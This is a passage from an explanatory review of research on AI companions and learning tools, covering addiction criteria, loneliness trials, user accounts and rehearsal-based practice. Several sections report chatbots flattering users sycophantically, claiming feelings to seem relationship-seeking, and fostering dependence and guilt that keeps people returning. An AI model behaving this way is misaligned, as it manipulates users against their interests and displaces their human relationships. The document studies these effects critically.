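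People usually want what they like, but the neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson showed that wanting can change without liking. When they removed nearly all the dopamine, a chemical messenger, from parts of rats' brains, the rats stopped looking for food and would have starved without tube feeding. But the rats still licked their lips as healthy rats do when the researchers put sugar solution in their mouths. Electrical stimulation of another brain area made rats eat more without any sign that they enjoyed the food more. In 1993 Robinson and Berridge proposed that addictive drugs make the wanting system more and more sensitive, so that craving grows even if pleasure doesn't.

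Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, looked for the same separation between liking and wanting in people who talk to AI. They had 2,028 British adults talk to a language model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activity to make some versions warm and "relationship-seeking", with jokes, claims to have feelings and signs of interest in the user, and others cold and formal. They randomly assigned participants to these versions. They measured liking by how likeable and engaging participants rated the model, and wanting by how sad participants felt when conversations ended.

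People rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale in the first session, but 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Sadness at the end of conversations rose by about 2 points a week in every group, and slightly faster with the relationship-seeking versions.

Kirk and colleagues also classified participants by whether their liking and wanting of the AI rose or fell over time. Both rose in 45.2% of participants and both fell in 18.1%. Another 13.8% came to like the AI more without wanting it more. The remaining 23.0% wanted it more while liking it less, which the researchers regard as a sign that dependency is forming. One additional person showed this pattern for every 23 who talked to a relationship-seeking version instead of a cold one, which implies rates of roughly 25% and 21%. When people also discussed personal and emotional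 topics instead of politics, there was one additional case for every 11 people.

These results are the best evidence that an AI's manner can make wanting and liking diverge, because the researchers assigned the manner at random. They are weaker evidence about compulsion. Most people with the worrying pattern would apparently have shown it with a cold model too. Much of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access, and sadness about that is different from craving. The researchers also fixed how often and how long people talked, so participants could not lose control of their use.

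### Heavy use and addiction

Mark Griffiths, a psychologist who studies gambling and gaming, describes addiction in terms of six components, all of which a person has to experience before he would call the behaviour an addiction. Hull, Williams and Griffiths (2013), in *Video game characteristics, happiness and flow as predictors of addiction*, apply them to gaming:

- **Salience:** the game becomes the most important thing in the player's life and fills his thoughts.
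- **Mood modification:** he plays to feel excited or to calm down, often as a way of coping.
- **Tolerance:** he needs more and more playing time to get the same effect.
- **Withdrawal:** he becomes irritable or physically unwell when he can't play.
- **Conflict:** playing damages his relationships, work or other interests, or he feels guilty and out of control.
- **Relapse:** after cutting down, he slides back into the old pattern.

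Under the World Health Organization's diagnosis, a person with gaming disorder has impaired control over gaming, gives it increasing priority over other interests and daily activities, and continues despite negative consequences, typically over 12 months. The American psychiatric manual, the DSM-5, lists nine criteria for internet gaming disorder, including lying about how much one plays, and requires at least five within 12 months. It classes the disorder as a condition that needs further research.

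The long period matters because symptoms come and go. Weinstein, Przybylski and Murayama (2017) followed 2,316 adults who regularly played online games. Nine met the American criteria at the start, and none still met them six months later.

Neither diagnosis sets a number of hours. *Craving as a transdiagnostic marker of addiction?* reports that some researchers insist on this because they fear clinicians will otherwise treat ordinary enthusiasm as an illness. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* likewise points out that similar amounts of companion use can go with casual enjoyment, occasional reassurance, or a central role in how someone manages their emotions.

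Charlton and Danforth (2007) tested which symptoms indicate addiction. They surveyed 442 players of the online game Asheron's Call and examined which answers clustered together. Conflict, withdrawal, relapse and letting the game crowd out other activities were the core symptoms of addiction. Thinking about the game a lot, feeling a thrill from it and wanting to play for longer were also common among players who were highly engaged but not addicted. A checklist that counts all these symptoms equally will label some enthusiasts as addicts.

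Tolerance is especially ambiguous for a system that matches challenge to skill. A student who needs harder equations to stay interested is behaving as the flow channel predicts. If she needs more hours to get the same relief from worrying about her exam, that is closer to what Griffiths meant by tolerance, but her usage record might look the same in both cases.

Hull and colleagues' study suggests that challenge contributes little to gaming addiction. They asked 110 gamers about nine elements of flow, their general happiness and their symptoms of addiction. The balance of challenge and ability had almost no correlation with addiction scores (0.02). Once the analysis controlled for the other factors, only one element of flow, a distorted sense of time, predicted those scores. Unhappiness was the strongest predictor, which fits the idea that people play compulsively to make up for something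 missing. But the study tested 15 predictors on a small sample, and its addiction score added up all the symptoms, including those Charlton and Danforth found in players who were keen but not addicted.

### Do the criteria fit chatbots?

Researchers who apply the addiction model to chatbots can point to personal accounts that closely match Griffiths's list. In *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed 334 Reddit posts and comments in which people described their own addictive use, and found symptoms in 197. One user tried to return to old hobbies but always ended up opening the chatbot, and kept deleting and reinstalling the app. Doing anything other than chatting made this person's chest hurt, and only the chats relieved the stress.

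| Griffiths's component | Share of the 197 accounts in Shen and colleagues | What it indicates, according to Charlton and Danforth |
|---|---|---|
| Salience | 55.3% | Engagement if it concerns thoughts, addiction if it crowds out other activities |
| Conflict | 32.0% | Addiction |
| Relapse | 22.8% | Addiction |
| Withdrawal | 19.3% | Addiction |
| Mood modification | 14.2% | Engagement, in the form of a thrill |
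| Tolerance | No figure | Engagement |

Salience, the most common symptom, is also the hardest to interpret, because Shen and colleagues define it to include both thoughts and behaviour. One of their examples is a user who was constantly thinking about how to continue the countless stories they had begun with chatbots, but many novelists could describe a similar preoccupation with their own stories. Conflict and relapse are harder to explain as enthusiasm, and they appear in a substantial minority of the accounts.

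According to Shen and colleagues, chatbots are addictive because they give people exactly what they want for very little effort. This is nearly the opposite of challenge-matched engagement. They distinguish three types of addiction: immersion in fictional role-play (125 cases), attachment to a companion (86), and continual pursuit of questions and information (13). The last group is small, but six of its nine members who reported symptoms described conflict with the rest of their lives, so use that looks like learning isn't necessarily healthy.

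The method can show that such experiences exist, but not how common they are. The researchers searched for posts about addiction, so nearly everyone they found already thought of their use as an addiction. Such self-descriptions can be misleading. In research on pornography, Joshua Grubbs and colleagues found that people who morally disapprove of it are more likely to consider themselves addicted, even if they use little of it. Some chatbot users may similarly call their use an addiction because they are embarrassed by it.

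In *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, Treuer and Incze (2026) propose that intensive chatbot use can work like a behavioural addiction and that, in vulnerable people, it may reinforce false beliefs and occasionally contribute to psychosis. Their paper is a viewpoint based on emerging clinical observations, so it is a reason to watch for such cases more than evidence of a general disorder.

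Critics reply that the model assumes what it should prove. Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming "AIholic"*, note that researchers had built at least four scales of "ChatGPT addiction" by adapting criteria for substance use. They argue that calling a behaviour addictive requires convincing evidence of negative consequences, impaired control, psychological distress and functional impairment, and they found no robust evidence of these. They worry that the label will lead to unnecessary treatment and excessive regulation of useful tools.

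A critical review by Impram, Szabo and colleagues in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* reaches a similar conclusion about companionship. The reviewers compared 12 studies of social robots and chatbots with strict psychological definitions, as Dolan (2026) describes in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*. In attachment theory, an attached person wants to stay close to someone, turns to them in distress, explores the world from the security they provide, and is upset by separation. The reviewers found that people form bonds that matter to them, but that the studies do not establish attachment in this full sense or a distinct addiction. They think it is a mistake to assume that warm feelings toward a machine lead step by step to a disorder.

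The review wasn't exhaustive, and the reviewers had to reconstruct their selection of studies because the original search records were lost. It also stops at 2025, before Shen and colleagues published their accounts. Some people may have an addiction even though the twelve studies fail to establish one.

Distress when a companion app changes can be a sign of compulsive use or of grief. When Replika removed erotic role-play, users responded with grief, anger and distress, which *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* compares to withdrawal. But people also grieve when they lose a friend, and distress at separation is a sign of attachment. To tell withdrawal from grief, researchers would need to know whether users could control their use before the change.

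Part of the dispute is about definitions, which more data won't settle. In a 2017 article in the journal *Addiction*, Kardefelt-Winther, Billieux and colleagues proposed that excessive behaviour should not count as addiction when it is a way of coping with another problem. Suppose a man talks to a chatbot for four hours a night because he is lonely, and has twice tried to cut down and failed. By that standard he may not be addicted, since the loneliness needs treatment rather than the chatbot use. Self-determination theory predicts that someone like him will find it hardest to stop. A clinician has to choose between these views to make a diagnosis, but a developer doesn't, because the man's failed attempts to cut down make his use compulsive in the ordinary sense, whatever its cause.

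### Do AI learning tools satisfy the three needs?

The clinical criteria cover only harm. A student who copies ten solutions and leaves after four minutes meets none of them, but she hasn't grown either. Under self-determination theory, growth should accompany satisfied psychological needs, which suggests a way to test for it. A few researchers have applied the theory to AI learning tools.

Shao, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Needs- and Attention-Aware AI Learning Tools for Engineering Education*, surveyed 206 engineering students in the United States about how chatbots affected them. The students reported the most benefit in relief from competence frustration, less in autonomy and the least in relatedness. This relief doesn't establish that they became more capable, because a student who is stuck on a circuit problem will feel it whether a hint lets her finish or the chatbot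 finishes for her.

Relatedness seems to be the weak point of AI tutors. *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (Vu, Shi and Hsu, 2026) tested whether this weakness comes from what a tutor writes or from what students believe about the tutor. In text chats, 27 programming students explained pieces of Python code to two tutors. They believed that one tutor was a human and the other an AI, but the same person wrote both tutors' messages. Median ratings of relatedness, autonomy support and enjoyment were higher for the tutor they believed was human. None of the differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, though a sample of 27 could easily miss a moderate difference.

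In interviews, students often doubted that an AI could really care about them, and some found its praise artificial. Believing a human was there made some students work harder but made others afraid of making mistakes or asking too many questions. An AI tutor may therefore offer less connection but also less pressure, which could be a reasonable trade-off for a student who has teachers and classmates.

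The exchange would be much worse for the lonely man, who comes to a companion mainly for relatedness. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, participants' sense that the AI understood them declined over the four weeks, and relationship-seeking versions brought no detectable improvement in emotional or social health. A companion may relieve loneliness for an evening without satisfying the need for relatedness.

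### Criteria for growth and compulsion

The theories and clinical lists agree most on two features, which obsessive passion, gaming disorder and Charlton and Danforth's core symptoms all share. The person can't put the activity aside, and it displaces other parts of their life. The theories and lists cover growth much less, so a change in ability needs separate evidence. For a tutor, that evidence is how the learner performs unaided. For a companion, there are only looser signs, such as whether the man writes the next invitation on his own.

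Later endorsement means that people, when asked some days afterwards, say they are glad they spent the time that way. The delay matters because both kinds of passion feel good during play, and because liking can fade while wanting persists. The answers can still be unreliable, since someone whose self-esteem depends on a game may defend all the time he spent on it, and someone who is ashamed of confiding in a chatbot may say he regrets conversations that helped him.

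These criteria can give conflicting results, as they do for the chess player, who is improving but can't stop playing. Adding them into one score would let his progress cancel out his loss of control. *Addictive use of social media scales are not necessarily measuring problematic behavior* (2026) raises a related doubt about questionnaires that reduce problematic social media use to a single total.

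| Criterion | In growth | In compulsion |
|---|---|---|
| Control over stopping | She closes the app when she planned to, and can skip a day without guilt | He keeps trying to cut down and failing, or deletes the app and reinstalls it |
| Effect on the rest of life | Sleep, work and friendships hold up or improve | The use crowds them out, and he continues although he sees the damage |
| Change in ability | A week later, she can do something without the AI that she couldn't do before | Often none, but skill may rise, as it does for the chess player |
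| Later endorsement | Days afterwards, she is glad she spent the time this way | He wishes he hadn't, or keeps returning although he enjoys it less |

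## What do companion apps do to the people who use them?

Researchers have found that AI companions relieve loneliness, but also that people who rely on them for company tend to be worse off than other users. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) credits companions with easing state loneliness, which is how lonely someone feels at the moment, but warns that heavy, emotionally dependent use can displace human contact. Someone new to a city might feel less lonely after talking to a companion each night and still have no friends there months later.

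To find out how a companion app affected someone, researchers would need to know how that person would have fared without it. Random assignment gives the best estimate because it makes groups alike on average in everything except what the researchers vary. But the trials so far have lasted only weeks, and the largest of them recruited ordinary adults who mostly weren't looking for a companion. Studies of committed users cover longer periods, but those users chose their companions, often for reasons that also affect how they feel.

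### Randomised trials

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice. They also assigned each person to personal topics (such as what they were most grateful for), impersonal topics (such as how historical events shaped technology) or a free choice of topic, which made nine groups in all.

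The table gives some results of the main analysis, which adjusts for each person's starting score, age, gender and daily time with the chatbot. A positive number means a higher score at the end.

| Outcome and scale | Engaging voice instead of text | Personal topics instead of free choice | More time per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness (1 to 4) | −0.03 | +0.03 | +0.03 |
| Socialising with people (0 to 5) | +0.03 (not significant) | No significant difference reported | −0.05 |
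| Emotional dependence on the chatbot (1 to 5) | −0.11 | −0.06 | +0.10 |
| Problematic use (1 to 5) | −0.04 | −0.03 | +0.04 |

Only the figures for voice and topic rest on random assignment, and they are very small. Loneliness averaged 2.22 at the start, so nobody would notice a change of 0.03 points. The comparison of voice with text also has a flaw. People with the engaging voice averaged 6.16 minutes of conversation a day and people with text averaged 4.35, but the analysis adjusts for this difference. If longer conversations do harm, the adjustment makes the engaging voice look better than it was for the people who received it.

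People who talked to the chatbot longer ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for how they had started. But participants chose how long to talk. The average was 5.32 minutes a day, and one person averaged nearly 28. If a participant's partner left her in the second week, the breakup could make her lonelier and also lead her to talk to the chatbot for half an hour a night. Adjusting for her loneliness at the start of the month wouldn't account for that. To test whether heavy use does harm, the researchers would have had to assign some people to five minutes a day and others to thirty.

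Loneliness and socialising both fell slightly across the whole trial. Fang and colleagues had no comparison group without a chatbot, and they acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain both changes. Their participants also differed from typical companion users. About 72% had never used a companion chatbot, and *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) reports that each person received $100 for completing the trial.

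In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, warm versions of a model had no detectable benefit over cold ones, and the results are compatible with only small effects in either direction. Emotional health was measured by combining questionnaires on depression, anxiety and well-being. The warm and cold groups differed on this measure by 0.00 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's scores spread. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of effects compatible with the data, was −0.05 to 0.05. For social health, which covered loneliness and social connection, the difference was 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10).

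The topic mattered slightly more. People who discussed personal and emotional subjects finished with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations below that of people who discussed government policy. Kirk and colleagues also compared both groups with a separate group of 1,506 people who talked to the AI only once. People who discussed policy for a month had better emotional health than this group, and people who discussed their feelings were no different from it. The researchers suggest that emotional conversations may be more a missed opportunity than a direct harm. The comparison with the single-conversation group is weaker than the others, because the researchers didn't randomly assign people to one conversation or twenty.

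People still wanted more of the warm versions. Right after a conversation, their mood had improved by about 2.5 points more on a 100-point scale than with cold versions, though this advantage shrank over the month. Their interest in seeking AI companionship in future also rose by about 6 points. These effects on attachment and demand peaked at a moderate level of warmth, somewhat above that of the median model released in 2025. At the end of the month, 44% of all participants spent extra time saying goodbye to their AI, though politeness probably explains some of this. Their odds of doing so were twice those of people who had talked to it once.

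Neither trial compared a chatbot with human company. Li made that comparison in *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot*, with 296 students in their first semester of university, when many people are lonely. For two weeks, each student either texted a randomly chosen fellow student every day, chatted with a supportive AI "friend", or wrote a one-sentence journal entry. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that only the students who texted a person became less lonely, and that the chatbot did no better than the journal.

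The human partners may have had an extra advantage. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, notes that the paired students had briefly met in person beforehand and that the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations. Students might also run into their human partners again, but that possibility is part of what makes human contact valuable, so a fair test shouldn't necessarily remove it.

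### Experiments in which companions helped

De Freitas and colleagues found a more favourable result in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, a series of experiments in the *Journal of Consumer Research*. According to the same review, talking to a companion temporarily relieved loneliness, both after a single session and over a week. It helped more than watching YouTube, keeping a journal or talking to an assistant built for tasks, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. Feeling heard by the companion seemed to explain the effect.

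This conflicts with Li's finding that a chatbot was no better than a journal. The length of the studies may explain some of the difference, since people can feel better after every conversation without becoming less lonely from one week to the next. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, the mood benefit faded, which fits this explanation. The chatbots also differed, and a design that makes people feel heard may work better than one that merely sounds supportive. No trial has compared the two designs over several months.

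The review also cites a six-week study in which college students given a wellness companion improved in emotional and general well-being, compared with students who weren't given one. Because the comparison group had no app, the improvement may have come from setting aside time for well-being, or from expecting an app to help, rather than from the companion itself. Still, the study ran longer than the other experiments, and its companion had a purpose beyond keeping the conversation going, so the disappointing results for general chatbots don't necessarily apply to every companion.

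Brief relief can also be worth having for its own sake. Eom and Renner (2026) interviewed 20 users for *Interpersonalized Affordances*. One described waking at night, unsure whether an asthma attack or an anxiety attack was coming on, with no friend or therapist to call. Talking it through with an AI helped. A questionnaire a month later could easily show no change in this person's well-being, even though the conversation helped that night.

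### People who already use companions

In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 adults in the United States who had chosen to use Character.AI, a platform where people talk to fictional characters, romantic partners and simulated therapists. Of these, 237 also donated their chat histories. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the study in 2026.

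Only 11.8% of users chose companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, but 51.0% described their chatbot in words such as "friend" or "romantic partner". Among those who donated chats, 92.9% had at least one conversation that the researchers classed as companionship.

People who used chatbots mainly for companionship reported lower well-being than other users. The coefficient was −0.48 after controlling for intensity of use, −0.28 after controlling instead for self-disclosure, and −0.22 after controlling instead for the size of people's social networks. The gap was wider among people who used the chatbot intensively and among those who told it more about themselves. Both patterns appeared only when the researchers relied on users' stated main reason, not when they inferred companionship from users' descriptions of the relationship. In general, intensive use was associated with higher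 well-being, so the survey is not evidence that time with a chatbot is bad for everyone.

Zhang and colleagues say they can't establish causality because they surveyed people only once. Stanford University (2026) nevertheless announced that opening up to chatbots about personal issues had made some people feel worse, even though the survey can't show this. The donated chats suggest that unhappiness could instead lead people to open up. Of the conversations with high self-disclosure, 60.8% involved emotional distress and 18.0% involved suicidal thoughts. Someone who tells a chatbot about suicidal thoughts was very probably unhappy before opening the app.

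The measure of well-being also makes the association harder to interpret. It averages six ratings, three of which concern loneliness, social support and a sense of belonging. People with few friends will therefore score low almost by definition, and they were also more likely to use chatbots for companionship. Still, the survey suggests that chatbots did not make up for missing friends. People with small social networks had lower well-being whether or not they used a chatbot for companionship, and the gap between small and large networks was about the same in both groups.

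The Gallup survey of young people that Gault described found a similar association in a much broader group. Those who had used AI as a friend were lonelier than those who hadn't. But about 93% of respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship, and 33% had used AI as a companion. Even if everyone without such a friendship had used a companion, nearly four in five companion users would still have had a close friend. People with close friends can still be lonely, however.

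Dependence and loneliness don't always go together either. *Chatbot Companionship* (2024), a study of active companion users, found no significant direct link between session length and loneliness. The researchers also sorted users into groups and found that problematic use was highest among "Lonely Moderate Users" and "Fulfilled Dependent Users". Measuring only loneliness would miss people who feel fulfilled but can't control their use.

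### Which comes first, the loneliness or the companion?

Companion apps may make people lonelier, lonely people may seek out the apps, or both may be true. Something else could also cause both loneliness and app use. For example, someone who moves to a city where they know nobody may become lonely and also have more free evenings to spend on an app. Repeated surveys can help separate these explanations. If the only link is that lonely people seek out the apps, then loneliness now should predict app use later, but app use now shouldn't predict loneliness later.

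Folk and Dunn surveyed adults in four English-speaking countries over 12 months, according to *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026). They found signs that loneliness and chatbot use each led to more of the other over time. One of the measures showed no sign that chatbot use increased loneliness, and the analysis was exploratory, so the evidence that loneliness leads people to chatbots is firmer. Repeated surveys also can't rule out the effects of events between them, such as a breakup like the one the woman in Fang and colleagues' trial went through.

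The Stanford group has since surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users for *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), and heard from 439 of them again about a year later. People who used chatbots intensively at the start tended to keep doing so, and they also moved towards using them for companionship and confiding in them more. This happened even to people who hadn't come for companionship. If the algebra student's tutor remembers her troubles and asks about them, she might start confiding in it too.

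Use at the start did not directly predict well-being a year later. The researchers instead found an indirect path, in which people who kept up their use had lower well-being at the second survey, mostly because they spent less time with other people in person. The size of such a path is the product of its two steps. For intensity of use, the link with time in company was −0.17, and the link between time in company and well-being was about 0.14:

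−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02.

A person whose use is one standard deviation more intense would be expected to score only about 0.02 standard deviations lower on well-being through this pathway.

Even this small figure may not reflect an effect of chatbots. The researchers asked about time with other people only in the second survey, at the same time as chatbot use and well-being, so they can't tell whether users withdrew from people because of the chatbot or talked to it more because they had already lost company. Nearly 63% of the original participants didn't return, and those who did had started with lower well-being and used chatbots less intensively. The researchers adjusted statistically for who returned, but no adjustment can show what happened to the people who didn't.

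A team at Aalto University used two years of social media data to study companion users in a quasi-experiment, which looks for effects without random assignment. HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* reports that companions gave comfort in the short term, but that seeking emotional support from them could pull users away from important human relationships in the long term. One of the researchers stressed that the effects depend heavily on context, according to Aalto University's article of the same title.

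These studies give stronger evidence that lonely people seek out companions than that companions make people lonelier. Influence in both directions best fits the evidence, but the evidence that companions increase loneliness consists of small associations among people who chose how much to use them. The trials, in which researchers assigned the use, found at most a tiny rise in loneliness, and Li's students were no worse off with a chatbot than with a journal. If companions do make people lonelier, it probably takes heavier or longer use than any of these trials required, and the man who spends four hours a night with a chatbot is far outside the range they tested.

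### Users' own accounts

Users' accounts can show how these effects come about. *Frictionless Love* (Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) has the largest collection and studies the roles that companions play. It started from 248,830 posts in seven Reddit communities. A language model was used to extract 8,207 exchanges between a person and a companion, assign each companion a role, and identify signs of Griffiths's six components of addiction. Of the ten roles, friend (36%) and romantic partner (31%) were the most common.

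Salience made up 32% of the signs for soulmates and 29% for romantic partners. Disruption of daily life was more prominent with coaches (25%) and guardians (19%), though people also credited them with personal growth and help with tasks.

The result for coaches complicates the case for challenge-matched engagement, because a coach is the role most likely to challenge its user. Coaches may not be causing the trouble. People may want a coach because their work or relationships are already suffering, and they are more likely to mention those problems when they write about a coach. But the finding is still a reason not to assume that a companion is safe just because it helps people pursue their goals, since someone could spend every evening planning a career with an AI coach and neglect both his job and his family.

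The signs of addiction are also loosely defined. One user sent an AI boyfriend a picture of a burrito and was left blushing and too distracted to work. Agarwal and colleagues count this as evidence of both mood modification and salience, but a person texting a new human boyfriend might well react the same way. Their model agreed with human annotators on 80% of the addiction signs, but both could be using a definition that is too broad. They also kept only the more popular posts from the Character.AI community, and dramatic stories tend to be popular.

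Namvarpour and Razi worked on two 2026 studies of teenagers' overreliance on companion apps. One analysed 318 Reddit posts by Character.AI users who gave their age as 13 to 17. Yamashita (山下, 2026) describes its findings in Japanese in *週89時間利用も……「AIキャラチャット」依存の10代たち*. Many of the teenagers had started because they were lonely, under stress, or missing support from parents and friends. Some went without sleep and meals, and one recorded 89 hours of screen time in a week, nearly 13 hours a day. Others felt guilty towards their characters after deleting the app, and some deleted and reinstalled it each time they felt low. Some tried to stop because they were ashamed of their use or feared they would never manage a human relationship. For some, the dependence faded after they made new friends or found a partner.

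The other study, *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026), covers far more accounts, with 17,053 quotations from 3,930 posts. Teenagers wrote about comfort, exploring who they were, and rehearsing difficult conversations, but also about dependence and trouble at school. Knowing that the companion was artificial did not protect them from guilt, grief or obligation towards it. This casts doubt on whether reminding users that a companion isn't human would prevent attachment.

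Neither study shows how common such problems are among teenagers. For the larger one, the researchers searched for posts with words that suggested attachment, distress or attempts to recover, and used a language model to identify those probably written by teenagers. In a check of 1,000 posts, about 95% of those the model labelled as teenage were labelled correctly, but it missed about a quarter of the teenage posts.

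Eom and Renner's interviews show a wider range of outcomes. Their 20 participants, also recruited through Reddit, lived in at least eight countries and had used companions for four months to five years. Some grew closer to their companions without planning to. One person created a character to help with a new job in healthcare, started talking to her about other things, and eventually called her a friend. Another first asked for a cookie recipe and came to rely on several chatbots for emotional support.

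Other participants needed their companions less over time. One talked to theirs less often after getting married, though they remained fond of it. Another saw the AI as a tool for coping with a stressful period and expected to stop using it afterwards. A third had used a therapeutic chatbot every day for six months to analyse social situations, then deleted it after realising "I can do it on my own".

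These accounts fit the theory that people turn to companions to make up for something missing, since some users felt less drawn to them once they had found it elsewhere. But only the person who had learned to analyse social situations described gaining an ability from the conversations themselves. That account is the closest evidence in these studies of someone doing well without the app, and it relies on one person's memory. None of the trials tested whether participants got better at dealing with other people.

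## How could a companion ask more of its user?

A tutor can give the algebra student a harder equation, but a companion has no syllabus, so it has to find challenges in the user's own life. It could ask the man in the new city to rehearse a conversation he dreads, or to discuss whether his colleagues are as cold as he thinks. It could also suggest that he go to the climbing club and talk about it afterwards, write the next invitation with less help, or ring his sister instead of opening the app. Researchers have tested rehearsal in several trials and compared agreeable chatbots with less agreeable ones over three weeks. The evidence for the other ideas is mostly indirect.

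### Rehearsing a hard conversation

*Rehearsal* (Shaikh, Chai and colleagues, 2023) describes a system for practising arguments. Users type messages to a simulated opponent, such as an angry customer. They can also see alternative wordings and how the opponent would respond to each. The system's advice comes from a theory of conflict resolution that favours discussing what each side needs over making threats or citing rules.

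The opponent has to be difficult enough to provide practice. When the researchers just told a language model to play the opponent, it gave in too quickly, even if the user had offered nothing. When they made the model rate how close the conflict was to resolution before each reply, it hardly ever gave in. In the final version, the model chooses a strategy for the opponent's next message before it updates that rating, and the opponent softens only after the user has made several cooperative moves.

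Shaikh and colleagues tested the system with 40 people. All of them received a short video lesson and a written summary, and half also practised with the simulated opponent. Everyone then argued by text, without help, with a researcher who didn't know who had practised. Those who had practised made about a third as many threats (1.0 per conversation against 2.9) and talked about the two sides' needs twice as often (3.0 times against 1.5). They were not significantly better at naming the strategies in a quiz. The test came straight after the training and involved a stranger in an invented dispute, so it doesn't show whether the benefit lasts or carries over to real disputes with people they know.

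Dolan (2026) reports in *Stanford scientists’ AI chatbot helps autistic adults improve face-to-face communication, studies show* that a chatbot called Noora has improved its users' face-to-face conversation. Noora presents a statement, such as a complaint about a stressful job. The user judges whether it is positive, negative or neutral, replies to it, and gets feedback on whether the reply was supportive. Researchers randomly assigned 30 autistic people aged 11 to 35 to use Noora for about four weeks or to join a waiting list. The Noora group aimed for ten exchanges a day, five days a week. In recorded conversations with another person, the group's share of suitably empathetic replies rose from about 17% to 51%, while the waiting-list group's share barely changed.

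This result comes closer than any other to a companion's version of the algebra test, because the researchers measured the skill without the AI present. But the trial was small, and Noora is a training program with prewritten scenarios. Its developers ruled out open-ended conversation and did not intend it to replace a friend. Nobody has shown that a companion could teach as well as Noora while also being a confidant.

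Practice seems to need feedback. In *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026) had 968 Americans comfort AI characters who had, for example, lost a job, in three four-minute conversations each. Only 2.9% of people who received no feedback improved by more than measurement error could explain, compared with 21.6% of those who received comments from an AI coach after each conversation. The coach raised the average empathy score by 0.98 standard deviations compared with no feedback, and two short instructional videos raised it by 0.55. The conversations were with AI and a language model scored them, although human judges largely agreed with the model about which were more empathetic.

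A companion that only plays the colleague may therefore give the man little useful practice. To be more useful, it would also have to tell him that he interrupted her story about her weekend with one of his own.

### Disagreeing with the user

Many chatbots are sycophantic, meaning they agree with users too readily. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had twelve conversations over three weeks. The researchers chose topics where automatic agreement could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

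People with the sycophantic chatbot ended up slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than people with the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a 7-point scale). They didn't spend less time with others, but they felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people they knew, which seemed to account for part of the difference. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that effortless understanding makes human company look worse by comparison. The effect is small, and the neutral chatbot presented several perspectives without taking sides, so the result supports avoiding constant agreement more than it supports arguing with users.

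*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) found that sycophantic replies also made people less willing to repair a conflict. These replies mentioned the other person and their point of view less often, which suggests that a companion could disagree mildly by asking about that person. If the man complains that everyone at work is cold, the companion could ask why his colleague brought up the climbing club. However, participants trusted the sycophantic model more and were more likely to want to use it again, so a company that optimizes for return visits would probably remove such questions.

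### Goals, fading support and other people

A companion can also help with something the user wants to achieve elsewhere. Vowels and colleagues tested this with Amanda, a chatbot for couples' problems, in a trial of 258 people who each had a specific conflict with their partner. Half discussed it with Amanda in a single session, and the other half wrote about it. Both groups reported improvements that lasted at least two weeks, and Scimex's *Can a chatbot help couples through their disagreements?* reports that the chatbot did about as well as the writing. Perhaps both groups benefited from thinking about the problem in an orderly way, which requires only a notebook. Unlike a notebook, a companion could ask a week later whether the user had talked to their partner, but a single-session trial can't test whether that would help.

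There is even less evidence for gradually reducing support. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) proposes a companion that "matures", becoming more independent and encouraging less dependence over time, but presents this as an idea to test. Such a companion might draft the first invitation with the man, only comment on the second, and leave him to write the third.

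A user's confidence would be a poor signal for when a companion should step back. In Kumar and colleagues' experiment, 87% of people thought they had shown a good deal of understanding, but only 9% had according to the model used to score them. Shaikh and colleagues found the opposite error. After practising, people argued more cooperatively but rated themselves as less cooperative than before. A companion should therefore reduce its help according to what users can do, which it can observe in a rehearsal but rarely in their lives.

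Encouraging contact with other people could plausibly help, since Li's students became less lonely by texting a fellow student. UBC Engineering's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* reports that, for users who had become emotionally attached to chatbots, building real-world relationships did most to reduce their dependence. But Li's team gave each student somebody to text, while a companion can usually only suggest that the man ring his sister. These studies don't show how often people would follow such a suggestion.

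### How companions acquire harmful traits

Some common features of companions discourage users from doing any of this. Knox and colleagues link these features to their likely causes and to the harm they could do. Most of these links are hypotheses, but they show where a designer could intervene.

A relationship with an AI companion has no natural end. Friends move away or lose interest, but software doesn't age, and a company earns more from users who stay. Developers who work in short product cycles may never see what a relationship is like after three years. The user then has to be the one to end the relationship, and may feel guilty about doing so. Knox and colleagues quote a Replika user who worried about what would become of his chatbot if he could no longer talk to it. Someone who feels this responsible may keep up a commitment he would otherwise drop, spending time and money on it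 and neglecting his other relationships.

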